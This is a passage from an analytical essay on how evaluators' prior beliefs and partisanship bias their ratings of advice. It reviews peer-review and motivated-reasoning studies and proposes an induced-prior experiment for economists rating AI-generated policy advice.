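Yet the experts also made larger errors on average when Franzoni and colleagues compared the rank each score implied with the rank the project later achieved. Experts' low scores were usually about right, but their very high scores were often too high. Reviewers can make large errors and still predict well, because a reviewer who gives every project 20 points too many still puts them all in the right order.

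Subtracting the same amount from every score would not fix these lopsided errors, because a deduction large enough to correct the experts' overly high scores would make their low scores, which were already accurate, too low. If economists err in the same way, a panel's scores would need different deductions for advice the panelists agree with and advice they disagree with. An economist's doubts about advice that contradicts her view might deserve more trust than her enthusiasm for advice that confirms it, though nobody has tested this on policy advice.

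Franzoni and colleagues could not say why experts overshoot. A preference for novel research did not seem to explain it. They suggest that experts may exaggerate the importance of their own field, look for confirmation of their beliefs, or deliberately promote their area. Their results depend on a statistical correction, because the outcomes of rejected proposals were missing. The correction assumes that a reviewer's workload affected which proposals the foundation chose but was unrelated to the proposals' quality. Reviewers also did not receive proposals at random, and proposals on mainstream subjects may be both easier to judge and more likely to reach an expert.

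### When closer reviewers are harsher

Other studies find that reviewers are tougher on work they know well. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016) analysed 1,450 evaluations that 1,044 reviewers gave to 725 biomedical funding applications. The reviewers knew who the applicants were. Reviewers who said they had more expertise tended to score more harshly, although individual scores varied widely. This pattern could change with the seniority of the reviewer and the applicant, which Gallo and colleagues take as a sign that social networks may have a subtle influence.

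Their result largely confirms an earlier experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, which used blinded review and measured expertise directly. There, too, reviewers whose knowledge was closer to a proposal's subject gave it lower scores. Gallo and colleagues suggest that experts may notice different information from other reviewers, or weigh strengths and weaknesses differently.

The studies measured different kinds of closeness, which may explain why these findings seem to contradict Li's. A reviewer who has cited an applicant probably values that applicant's approach, and may gain when it attracts money and attention. A reviewer can know a subject well without having either of those reasons to be generous. Blind review also hides the applicant's identity, so a reviewer cannot knowingly favour a colleague. Knowledge of a subject may therefore make reviewers harsher, while attachment to a person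 or a school of thought may make them more generous. Attachment could also make reviewers harsher, since, as Li points out, they may see applicants in their own area as competitors.

The studies of harshness do not show whether the harsh scores were deserved, because they compare reviewers' scores with one another and not with how the research turned out. An expert who finds a fatal flaw in the statistics will score a proposal lower than a colleague who missed it. Raising all the experts' scores to offset their harshness would do little harm if every expert were equally strict, but it would reward flawed proposals if experts were strict only about those. Franzoni and colleagues found that experts' low scores were usually accurate, which is some reason to take such harshness seriously.

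For a panel of economists, the equivalent of closeness is having worked on rent control, not agreeing with a recommendation about it. Whether an economist agrees depends on what the adviser recommends, but her expertise doesn't. These studies are therefore more directly relevant to choosing the panel than to deciding whether to subtract agreement from its ratings.

An analyst who learned the right answers to some of the questions could still use Li's comparison of slopes and levels. Suppose specialists give an average of 8 to right advice and 5 to wrong advice, and generalists give 6.5 and 5.5. The specialists rate advice half a point higher overall, but the gap between their ratings of right and wrong advice is three points, compared with one for the generalists. Deducting half a point from every specialist's rating would remove their extra generosity without changing the gap. Subtracting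 the effect of agreement would narrow the gap, because specialists agree with right advice more often and would lose more points on it.

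## Telling informed priors from partisan ones

Subtracting agreement from ratings tends to do harm when the economists' priors are informed and can help when they are partisan. A prior is *informed* if an economist formed it from evidence and it is right more often than chance. It is *partisan* if she holds it out of loyalty, interest or preference, whatever the evidence. An analyst who could tell the two apart could subtract only the partisan part. But the analyst may not be able to do so from how economists react to new information, because people whose opinions have different origins can react the same way.

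### The same reaction from different causes

Suppose two economists both say they are 80% sure that rent caps reduce the supply of housing. One has read studies that justify 80%. The other has seen evidence that justifies only 50%, but her party opposes caps, and her wish to agree with her party multiplies her odds by four. Both then read a study whose results are three times as likely if caps do not reduce supply. The informed economist's odds fall from 4:1 to 4:3, or 57%. The partisan economist's evidence now justifies odds of 1:3, but her wish multiplies them by four, so she also arrives at 57%.

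Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, proves a general version of this. In a simple model, people want to be accurate but also to reach a particular conclusion. Each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no preferred conclusion who follows the rules of probability and starts from different priors, but holds the same beliefs after any information. Comparing how members of different parties respond to evidence therefore can't show which of them believe what they want to believe. An economist whose reactions fit the rules of probability could still be partisan.

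The two economists would also give the same ratings to the same advice, so the analyst would estimate the same agreement effect for both. Only their track records would differ, because the well-read economist would be right more often over many questions.

### Experiments that switch the conclusion or the endorser

Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when a person bends her reasoning towards a conclusion she wants. Many experiments on it hold the evidence fixed and vary whether people will like it. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, describe two common designs. In one, researchers describe the same methods as reaching a politically welcome or unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or hostile political source. If people rate the welcome version higher, researchers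 usually conclude that political motives affected their reasoning.

Dan Kahan used the first design in an experiment that the same three researchers discuss in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020). Americans took a short test of analytic thinking. Kahan told some that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People on the left rated the test as more valid when they heard that believers scored higher, and people on the right did the reverse. The difference was largest among those who had scored well.

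Switching the study's result changes more than whether a reader welcomes it. People on the left and right have probably read different things about climate change, and they have different beliefs about who thinks carefully. The unwelcome result also contradicts those beliefs, and people judge evidence that contradicts their beliefs more harshly even when politics isn't involved. Random assignment can't separate the two influences, because each version of the study changes both.

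Switching the endorser has a similar flaw. Druckman and McGrath point out that a voter may follow her party's endorsement because she thinks the party is a good judge of policy. She may also move away from a message because she thinks its author wants things she opposes, which can be a sensible inference. They conclude that the evidence on climate opinions fits an honest search for the truth as well as it fits motivated reasoning. They claim only that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare.

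### The case for still inferring motivated reasoning

Partisans' tendency to treat information more favourably when it suits their politics is well established, but its cause is disputed. In *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, Ditto and colleagues (2018) combined the results of many studies and found an average correlation of 0.245 between the political slant of information and how favourably partisans treated it (0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives).

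Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, tried to measure separately how beliefs and preferences bias people's judgments of research. Across four studies with 4,010 participants, some people judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its results, and others judged it afterwards. The early judgments served as an impartial benchmark. Participants also reported what they believed, such as whether a policy works, and what they wanted, such as whether they supported it. Beliefs and preferences each biased the ratings of people who knew the results, even when the analysis controlled for the other.

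Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, call such designs a first step, but warn that people may believe a policy works because they support it, or support it because they believe it works. Measurement error can also make preferences appear to affect ratings when they don't. Suppose only beliefs affect ratings, survey answers correlate 0.9 with people's real beliefs, and preferences correlate 0.7 with them. A regression of ratings on both will give survey answers a weight of 0.76 and preferences a weight of 0.22, because the survey misses part of each person's belief and their preference helps predict that part.

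Kahan's reply relies on issues that are unfamiliar to people. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that partisans have no meaningful priors about a novel issue, so if they disagree about information on it, their disagreement is a sign of motive. This is less convincing because people can bring relevant beliefs to new issues. Someone who thinks regulators usually overreact, for example, has a prior about regulating a technology she has never heard of.

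Some of the disagreement is about what counts as bias. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two views. One holds that it is rational to be more critical of evidence that contradicts a well-founded outlook, and the other that people should judge a study's methods the same way whatever it found. They add that relying on earlier evidence is only as rational as the way a person gathered it. An analyst with a panel can avoid part of this argument because she needs to know only how often an economist's priors are right, not whether the economist reasons properly. A partisan's priors can also be right, either by luck or because her party is right.

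### Scoring evaluators on known answers

The most direct approach is to test the economists on questions whose answers the analyst already has. Roger Cooke's "classical model", from *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), does this for experts who estimate quantities. For every question, each expert gives three numbers that she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If she is well calibrated, then of the answers to 20 test questions, about one should fall below her lowest number, nine in each of the two ranges between her numbers, and one above her highest.

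Her calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert with two answers below her range, eight in each middle range and two above scores about 0.62, while one with five answers in each of the four positions scores about 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that she can't do well by giving uselessly wide ones. Experts below a chosen calibration threshold get no weight, and the rest are weighted in proportion to the product.

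Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017). They calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and applied them to the rest. The weighted combination scored better overall than a simple average of the experts in 26 of the 33 studies. It scored better because its ranges were narrower, although it was somewhat less well calibrated.

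For the panel's yes-or-no questions, if the economists' errors are independent, the analyst could weight each prior by the logarithm of the economist's odds of being right. Someone who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who is right half the time gets zero. This treats the prior as evidence separate from the rating. The weights don't depend on why an economist holds her opinions, so a partisan with a good record keeps her influence.

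The method needs many questions. If an economist's true accuracy is 70%, her score on 20 questions has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so she is hard to distinguish from a colleague whose true accuracy is 60%. Weighting by accuracy also doesn't correct shared mistakes. If ten economists have similar records because they all trust the same paper, the analyst will count that paper ten times.

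### Paying for accurate answers

Some partisan answers are insincere. Druckman and McGrath explain that a person asked whether unemployment rose under a certain president may use the question to support her party. If so, her recorded prior isn't what she believes, and paying her for a correct answer gives her a reason to report her real belief.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues asked Americans factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually give different answers, and offered some participants small payments for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between the parties by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%, which suggests that many people had been guessing in their party's favour. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and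 Kabir Khanna likewise found that accuracy incentives reduced partisan differences in reports about the economy.

Paying people for correct answers can't remove a belief they sincerely hold for partisan reasons. The loyal economist in the earlier example really is 80% sure, so she would bet accordingly. People may also give the answer they expect the researchers to mark as correct, which shrinks the gap between partisans' answers without bringing their beliefs closer together.

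The panel's policy questions have no answer key, so the analyst could pay for correct answers only on other questions that have one. She could add 30 of these to the survey, offer payment for a random half of them and compare the answers. If payment didn't change how closely the economists followed their parties, she could be more confident that the unpaid priors were sincere. An economist who answers anonymously and has no campaign to defend probably has little reason to pretend. For her, a "don't know" option may help more than payment, because it keeps guesses out of the data.

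### Messages with a known correct response

Little's result depends on researchers not knowing how a person with given beliefs should respond to new information. Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing information for which they can calculate the right response. In the first study of *Bayesian or biased?*, 501 Americans judged the truth of 16 political statements. After each judgment, they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew was correct two times in three. Someone who had been 80% sure of a statement should have moved to 89% after TRUE and to 67% after FALSE. Analytic thinkers generally came closer to this standard than other participants did. Tappin and colleagues found little evidence that analytic thinkers' deviations from it were more partisan, although Kahan's experiment had suggested they might be.

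Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, used messages that should not change a person's mind. Participants guessed a figure, such as the US murder rate at the end of Obama's presidency, by choosing a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was above or below their guess. The message came either from a source that always told the truth or from one that always lied, and participants estimated how likely it was that the message came from the truthful one.

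A person who thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower should expect either source to say "higher" half the time. Hearing "higher" therefore gives her no evidence about which source the message came from. Both messages fit her prior equally well, so ordinary doubt about implausible claims can't explain why she would prefer one.

Participants nevertheless thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be truthful than messages against it. The difference appeared on eight of the nine political topics and was larger among stronger partisans. On neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, trust was between these two levels. Payment for each answer depended on accuracy, so the effect persisted under the kind of incentive that Bullock and colleagues used. If we assume that trust was centred on 50%, participants treated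 a message favouring their party as evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 to 1, that its source was honest. This bias is real but small compared with the difference that an informed prior can make.

Thaler also found that participants trusted the lying source 6 points more than the truthful one. A false message always pushes a person further in the direction of her existing error, so this pattern suggests that the motives behind her reactions also helped cause the error. Little other evidence connects people's present motives to the origin of their priors.

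The design measures bias much more precisely in groups than in individuals. Thaler's standard error of 0.6 points came from 7,902 answers, which implies that single answers varied by very roughly 27 points. With that much variation, an analyst would need about 300 messages to measure one economist's bias with a standard error of 3 points. Some participants may also have misreported the midpoint of their beliefs, although Thaler's checks suggest that this did not produce the result.

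An economist whose partisan loyalty shaped her opinions years ago, and who has reasoned correctly from them since, would pass both tests. Her prior could be entirely partisan in origin without this showing in how she handles a new message.

Lilley and Wheaton (2024) used people's own hypothetical reactions as the standard. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reports that people changed their beliefs less when they learned something as a fact than when they considered it as a hypothesis, especially if it was unwelcome. But a hypothetical question, unlike a fact, may invite people to accept the information for the sake of argument.

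### Changing the order of the information

Little and Nunnari wanted a test that would work with ordinary political arguments. The order in which a rational person learns a set of facts should not affect her final beliefs. If a party's endorsement biases how people read arguments, it should influence them more when they see it before the arguments than after.

Their first experiment used real US ballot propositions. Endorsements from people's own party influenced how they said they would vote more than twice as much as an argument in favour did, but the endorsements had no more influence when they came first. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those who argued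 against. When they knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

Order can also affect beliefs through memory, and the absence of an order effect doesn't show that people's existing opinions are free of motive. Even so, the results suggest that, as a precaution, the analyst should collect priors without asking economists to defend them, and should be more suspicious of those who have argued publicly about rent control than of those who merely vote for a party with a position on it.

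Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that only experiments that manipulate people's motives can tell informed priors from partisan ones, and that nobody has yet done this cleanly. Researchers can also assign beliefs at random, so they don't have to ask where the beliefs came from.

### Judges inside and outside the law

The methods so far compare people with a standard of reasoning. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Dan Kahan and colleagues (2016) instead compared professionals with the public, giving legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and about 800 members of the public. In one problem, a group had left water containers in a desert, and participants had to decide whether this broke a law against littering. The researchers varied legally irrelevant details that would appeal to people with different cultural values.

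Kahan and colleagues found that the public's answers followed their values but the judges' and lawyers' answers did not. The law students were only a little less biased than the public. On climate change and the legalisation of marijuana, though, the judges were as divided along cultural lines as everyone else. The researchers concluded that legal training and experience protect people from this bias, but only in decisions that call for legal reasoning.

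This is encouraging for a panel of experts, and suggests that the analyst should treat an economist's prior differently depending on whether the question falls within her field. A specialist in housing may have an informed view of rent caps and a partisan one of immigration. The comparison with law is limited, though, because the researchers could write problems in which the political details were legally irrelevant. A judge could correctly ignore immigration when deciding what a littering law means. In economics, the politically charged part is often the question itself, so an economist asked to judge a rent cap can hardly set aside her opinion of rent caps.

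The judges also knew they were in a study, and the problems were hypothetical. A judge with a reputation for impartiality may be more careful on such a test than in a long case with sympathetic parties.

### Subtracting only what allegiance predicts

An analyst who can't discover why each economist holds an opinion might still remove the part of it that the economist's politics predict. In an invented example, 80% of economists who support the Blue party oppose rent caps, compared with 40% of those who support the Green party. The adviser recommends against caps. Everyone who agrees rates the advice 7 and everyone who disagrees rates it 5, so the slope of ratings on opinion is 2 points.

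The ordinary correction subtracts 2 points from the rating of every economist who agrees. The selective correction multiplies the slope by the share of an economist's party that agrees, then subtracts the result from her rating, whether or not she agrees herself.

| Economist | Rating | After the ordinary correction | Selective deduction | After the selective correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, opposes caps | 7 | 5 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
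| Blue, supports caps | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Green, opposes caps | 7 | 5 | 0.8 | 6.2 |
| Green, supports caps | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 4.2 |

The ordinary correction removes all of the economists' disagreement. The selective correction gives both parties an average rating of 5 but keeps the 2-point difference between members of the same party who disagree. The highest adjusted rating comes from the Green economist who opposes caps, unlike most of her party. This seems sensible, because her opinion may be based on evidence and can't be explained by her party.

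The analyst can infer political viewpoints from patterns in the ratings instead of asking evaluators their party. She may not need the correction if the panel is balanced. If Green economists were the mirror image of Blue ones, with only 20% against caps, and the panel had equal numbers of each, the average deduction would be 1 point both for advice against caps and for advice in favour, so the comparison between the two recommendations would not change.

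### When allegiance predicts the truth

The selective correction assumes that each party is right about as often as it is wrong. To see how much this assumption matters, we can extend the earlier model, using a reading effect of 0.3, an agreement effect of 0.4 and the same amount of noise. Suppose allegiance predicts half the variation in agreement, and the other half has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness. The table shows the resulting correlation between ratings and correctness. "Usually right" means that agreement with the party line has a correlation of 0.5 with correctness, and "usually wrong" means −0.5.

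| The evaluators' party line | Raw rating | After the ordinary correction | After the selective correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right as often as wrong | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Usually right | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Usually wrong | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.47 |

When the facts favour neither side, the selective correction helps slightly, but the ordinary one does serious damage. When the facts favour the evaluators' side, the selective correction lowers the correlation from 0.57 to 0.39. Even if the analyst knew exactly how allegiance affects ratings and subtracted only that effect, the correlation would still fall to 0.47.

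Suppose the Blue party's position is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an adviser is independently right on 70%. The adviser's advice is then right 90% of the time when it matches the party line, but only 37% of the time when it contradicts it. An analyst who removes the influence of the party line discards that information, even if the economists follow the party out of blind loyalty.

Druckman and McGrath write that Democrats tend to accept the scientific consensus that human activity is a primary cause of climate change, while Republicans are much less likely to. On this question, the part of a person's prior that her party predicts is informative about the truth. Removing it would lower Democrats' ratings of correct advice and raise Republicans' ratings of it. A balanced panel has the same weakness, because it gives the mistaken side an equal say.

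Allegiance can also result from evidence. Some economists may have joined a party because they had studied its policies and thought the policies would work. Their party then predicts their opinion of rent caps, but their study of the policies explains both their membership and their opinion.

The analyst could test the assumption by checking how often each party's position was right on questions with known answers. If the Blue position was right on half of them, she would have some reason to use the selective correction. But a party may have been right about past price controls and wrong about the current one. She would also have to choose which past questions to count, and people with different politics would probably choose different ones.

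### From checkable questions to policy questions

Accuracy weights, payment and the check on party lines all depend on questions with known answers, but the analyst wants to use the results on questions whose answers are unknown. Colson and Cooke's tests don't show whether this works, because they used some of the questions with known answers to predict performance on the rest, never on the questions the experts had been hired to answer.

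An economist who reads carefully and admits uncertainty on one subject probably does so on others. But many checkable questions, such as last year's rate of housebuilding, can be answered by remembering a published figure, while judging a rent cap's effect requires estimating what would have happened without it. The judges in Kahan and colleagues' study show that someone can be impartial on one kind of question and partisan on another.

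Suppose economists answer 65% of checkable questions correctly on average, and their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. One of them gets 16 out of 20, or 80%. Much of her lead is probably luck, and the best estimate of her true accuracy on these questions is about 70%. If accuracy on checkable questions has a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy on policy questions, and both have the same average and spread, her expected accuracy on policy questions is about 67%. She led by 15 points on the checkable questions, but her expected lead on policy questions is only about 2 points, which hardly justifies giving her much more weight than her colleagues.

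The analyst can better tell informed priors from partisan ones by choosing test questions that resemble the real ones. She could ask economists what happened to rents after reforms that have since been well studied, or ask them to predict the results of finished but unpublished policy trials. The best test questions would also be ones on which the parties disagree, since an economist's record on uncontroversial questions is weak evidence of how she handles controversial ones.

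She can then split the test questions by subject to check whether accuracy in one carries over to another. If economists who did well on taxes also did well on housing, their accuracy may extend to policy questions that nobody can check. If it doesn't carry over even from taxes to housing, she has no reason to expect it to extend to those questions.

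## Giving evaluators their beliefs at random

When an analyst can't tell where an economist's opinion came from, the analyst can try to give her one at random. For each policy question, a coin toss decides whether the economist reads background material arguing for the policy or against it. If the material persuades her, she holds an *induced prior*, as opposed to the *natural prior* she would have brought to the question herself. The coin toss is unrelated to whether the policy works, so induced priors are right half the time on average. If economists still rate advice higher when it matches their induced priors, the difference is due to the agreement effect alone.

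In the worked model, the slope with natural priors was γ + βρ, or 0.55. With induced priors, ρ is zero, so the slope is γ, or 0.40. The slopes differ by 0.15 because natural priors are correlated with the truth. This gap alone doesn't determine ρ, since a reading effect of 0.6 and a ρ of 0.25 would produce the same gap.

In the model, comparing economists who have different natural priors but read the same recommendation would also give 0.40. But real economists who disagree about rent caps probably differ in other ways too. Assigning economists to the two groups by coin toss makes the groups alike on average except in what they have just read.

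Even a perfect experiment of this kind doesn't isolate prejudice, because γ also includes an economist's reasonable doubts about advice that contradicts what she learned from the packet.

### Experiments that planted beliefs

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) reported an experiment of this kind with advanced graduate students in the sciences. According to *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998), Koehler instilled weak or strong beliefs about two fictitious issues, then showed the students research reports with either high- or low-quality evidence. Because the issues were fictitious, no student could have known anything about them beforehand.

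The students rated reports that agreed with their new beliefs higher in quality than reports that disagreed, and the difference was larger when the beliefs were strong. This is better support for recording the panel's priors as probabilities than the experiment with photographs of faces, because that experiment measured changes in belief, not ratings. The effect was also larger for general judgments of a report than for specific ones. An analyst might therefore reduce γ by asking economists narrow questions, such as whether a study cited in the advice had a suitable comparison group, instead of for one overall score.

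Koehler argued that the pattern could be defensible on Bayesian grounds. He also presented evidence that scientists endorse their profession's usual norms, including setting personal biases aside. The students may not have seen what they were doing as bias.

In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, Brewer and Chinn (1994) used reading passages to shape what 72 undergraduates believed about dinosaurs. A third read about 1,300 words arguing that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, a third read about 1,500 words arguing that they were cold-blooded, and the rest read a short passage on how warm-blooded and cold-blooded animals differ. The two arguments created strong opposing beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers of the warm-blooded passage rated that theory 5.5 points above its rival, and readers of the cold-blooded passage rated theirs 5.9 points higher.

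Everyone then read one piece of evidence, for example that dinosaur bones show a growth pattern found only in warm-blooded animals, and rated it from 0 (false) to 10 (true).

| Relation of the evidence to the reader's theory | Average belief in the evidence |
|---|---|
| Consistent | 8.0 |
| Inconsistent | 6.0 |
| Reader had no induced theory | 7.8 |

Nearly all of the 2-point difference comes from readers doubting evidence that contradicted their theory. They rated evidence that confirmed it about the same as people without a theory did. Naveed and Fain's results on sycophantic chatbots also looked more like a penalty for contradiction than a reward for agreement.

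These figures can be compared roughly with the model, whose γ of 0.40 was invented. Brewer and Chinn's statistics imply that ratings varied by about 2 points within each group, which puts the effect of agreement at about 0.45 on the model's scale, so 0.40 is at least plausible. But the students rated whether the evidence was true, not how well someone had argued for it, so the effect could largely reflect sensible inference.

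### What professionals do with their own beliefs

Koehler's second study surveyed working scientists on opposite sides of the debate over extrasensory perception (ESP), without manipulating their beliefs. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the paper, he mailed a hypothetical study to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, and 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the sceptics replied. The hypothetical study was a ganzfeld experiment, in which a "receiver" tries to pick up an image from a "sender" somewhere else. Versions of the report differed in their results and in their quality, including how the researchers had randomised the images and whether the judges were blind. Some parapsychologists got a version with no results.

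Both camps rated the study more favourably when its results matched their beliefs. The effect was larger among the sceptics, but the difference between the camps was only marginally significant, and only about 39 sceptics had replied. The sceptics may have been more prejudiced, more certain, or more often right. If telepathy doesn't exist, their harshness towards positive results helped them reach the correct conclusion, and adjusting for prior beliefs would make their ratings worse and the parapsychologists' ratings better. The survey could not distinguish these explanations, because its participants came with their own beliefs and whatever knowledge was behind them.

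Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, varied the findings shown to reviewers. He sent a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers for a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology, and 67 returned reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their interest in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists almost uniformly denied this effect. Mahoney kept the introduction and methods the same but swapped the labels on the graph, so that some reviewers saw results that supported the behaviourist view and others saw results that contradicted it. Another group saw no results, and two more saw ambiguous results with opposite interpretations.

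On a scale from 0 to 6, the average ratings for three of these versions were:

| What the reviewers rated | Supportive results | Contrary results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the topic | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Methods | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

Reviewers rated identical methods 1.8 points lower when the results were unwelcome. Because Mahoney assigned the versions at random, the results must have caused the difference. But he inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal rather than measuring them, and he had no comparison group of psychologists with the opposite view. His experiment therefore can't show how much of the effect came from the reviewers' beliefs and how much from one set of results being easier for any psychologist to accept. It also can't separate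 prejudice from knowledge, since a behaviourist might have had good evidence that rewards were harmless.

The manuscript contained a misprint: it described eight children divided equally into three groups, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers with supportive results mentioned the problem, compared with 10 of the 14 with contrary results. Disagreement seems to have made reviewers check more carefully, so the reading effect, β, may itself depend on agreement. The evidence is thin, though. Among reviewers with ambiguous results, more noticed the mistake when the discussion supported their side (7 of 13) than when it opposed it (4 of 14).

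*Preexisting Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations* (Doebel and Hassani, 2023) found that existing beliefs influenced how both groups evaluated hypothetical findings, and influenced the scientists more. But only graduate students and faculty recognised weak experimental results. Expertise may therefore increase both γ and β, in which case an agreement effect measured on undergraduates would understate the effect among economists. However, the scientists' beliefs were not randomly assigned, so the larger effect may partly reflect what they knew.

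### Assigning a side or supplying a fact

An experimenter can also assign people a side and let them form the belief themselves. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues had pairs negotiate a settlement in a traffic-injury case as plaintiff and defendant. Both read the same case materials. When they learned their roles before reading, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. Knowing their side apparently changed how they interpreted the evidence.

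Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found a similar effect outside the laboratory, in *Self-Persuasion* (2022). International debating competitions assign speakers to one side of a motion at random. The speakers' factual beliefs shifted towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in its case. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, and the speakers were experienced debaters who knew their side had been chosen at random. But it persisted after they had heard the other side's arguments for an hour, and when the payment for accuracy was ten times higher.

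Assigning sides gives people a motive as well as a belief. A debater wants to win, and a plaintiff wants more money. If economists argued for rent caps and then rated advice about them, the slope would include the effect of wanting to have been right. That estimate could be useful to an analyst who suspected her real panel of campaigning, but it would overstate γ for a disinterested panel. Wanting a conclusion can affect judgment even when people haven't argued for it. MacCoun describes an experiment in which students took a test for an invented enzyme. Those who got bad news scrutinised the test more closely and were more than twice as likely to retest themselves. They also thought the associated disease was less serious and more common than other students did, which is hard to explain as careful reasoning.

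Researchers can also change beliefs by supplying facts. In Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin's *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators guessed whether job candidates had scored above a certain mark on a mathematics and science test. The researchers told each evaluator what share of the men and what share of the women in a pool of 50 had scored above that mark. Each share was either 60% or 40%, in all four combinations. These facts were true, so an evaluator who was more optimistic about a candidate from a 60% group was using knowledge. The measured effect of such beliefs on ratings would again be γ + βρ.

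The other group's share was irrelevant to a candidate's chances. If 60% of men were above the mark, a man's chances were the same whatever the figure for women. Yet when evaluators could choose how much evidence to see, they were 6 percentage points more likely to classify a candidate from a 60% group as above the mark if the other group's share was 40% instead of 60%. That difference can't reflect knowledge about the candidate, so it serves the same purpose as assigning beliefs at random.

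Coffman and colleagues also found that beliefs affect how much evidence people look at. Evaluators could buy up to five more clues about a candidate's score for 5 cents each, and in nearly a quarter of cases they bought none. On average, the comparison between men and women had biased the first impressions of those who bought none more than those of evaluators who bought some. Evaluators who could choose how many clues to see made mistakes in 25% of cases, compared with 16% for those who had to see all five. An economist who can stop reading when she thinks she has seen enough may therefore give a rating based on little except her prior.

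### A design for AI advice

Nobody seems to have used induced priors to correct ratings of policy advice, but published experiments contain most of what such a study would need. The study could run as follows.

1. For each question, the analyst prepares two packets of equal length, one for the policy and one against it. All the facts are true, but each packet leaves out the other side's case. Brenner et al. used short packets like these, with plaintiff or defendant arguments from real lawsuits, in a study where 137 students predicted how juries would vote.
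2. A separate coin toss for each economist and question decides which packet she reads. A third group reads neutral background of the same length.
3. She states how likely the policy is to succeed, which shows whether the packet worked.
4. She reads a page of advice from the AI system. The analyst fixes the page in advance, so every economist sees the same text whatever she now believes.
5. She scores the advice from 0 to 10, then answers specific questions about its evidence.
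6. The analyst gives her the missing packet, explains the coin toss and asks for her belief again.

A matched group of economists rates the same pages with the beliefs they already hold and no packets. Masnick and Zimmerman did something similar in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, where 94 participants predicted a study's outcome before reading about it. Participants whose prediction came true rated the methods more highly and found the results more obvious, important and interesting. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) used both approaches to study how a first impression of an option affects the evaluation of later information, manipulating the impression in two experiments and measuring it in another.

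Both groups need the same description of the AI adviser, because an economist's trust in it will affect how they treat disagreement with it. The exact description may not matter much. In the face experiment, Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants how the AI had learned its task and how accurate it was, and their beliefs changed in much the same pattern as those of participants who weren't told.

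Choosing the questions is harder. If the analyst picks obscure ones, the packets will easily create beliefs, but the matched group will have no natural priors for comparison. On familiar questions, such as rent caps, the matched group will have strong opinions, but the packets will barely change anyone's mind.

She can still use packets that move beliefs only a little, as long as she divides the change in ratings by the change in agreement. Suppose the advice opposes rent caps. Economists who read the packet against caps put the chance that caps are harmful at 70% on average and give the advice an average rating of 6.6. Those who read the packet for caps average 50% and 6.2. Agreement differs by 0.2 and ratings by 0.4, so moving agreement from 0 to 1 would add 2 points to the rating. Statisticians call the coin toss an *instrument*, and a weak instrument makes the estimate less precise. If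 the packets account for only a tenth of the variation in beliefs, the standard error is about three times what it would be if they determined beliefs completely.

### What packets may do besides changing the belief

The division works only if a packet affects ratings through the reader's belief and in no other way. That assumption is doubtful. An economist who has just read the case against caps knows the main studies, so she may find advice that cites them easier to follow, or less impressive because they are familiar. The packet would then affect her rating through how she reads the advice as well as through whether she agrees with it.

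The analyst can reduce the problem by keeping the evidence in the packets separate from the evidence in the advice. She can also plant a small mistake in each page, as Mahoney did by accident, and count how often each group finds it. If readers of both packets find it equally often, they have probably read with similar care. If readers who disagree find it more often, there isn't a single γ to subtract, because agreement has also changed the reading effect.

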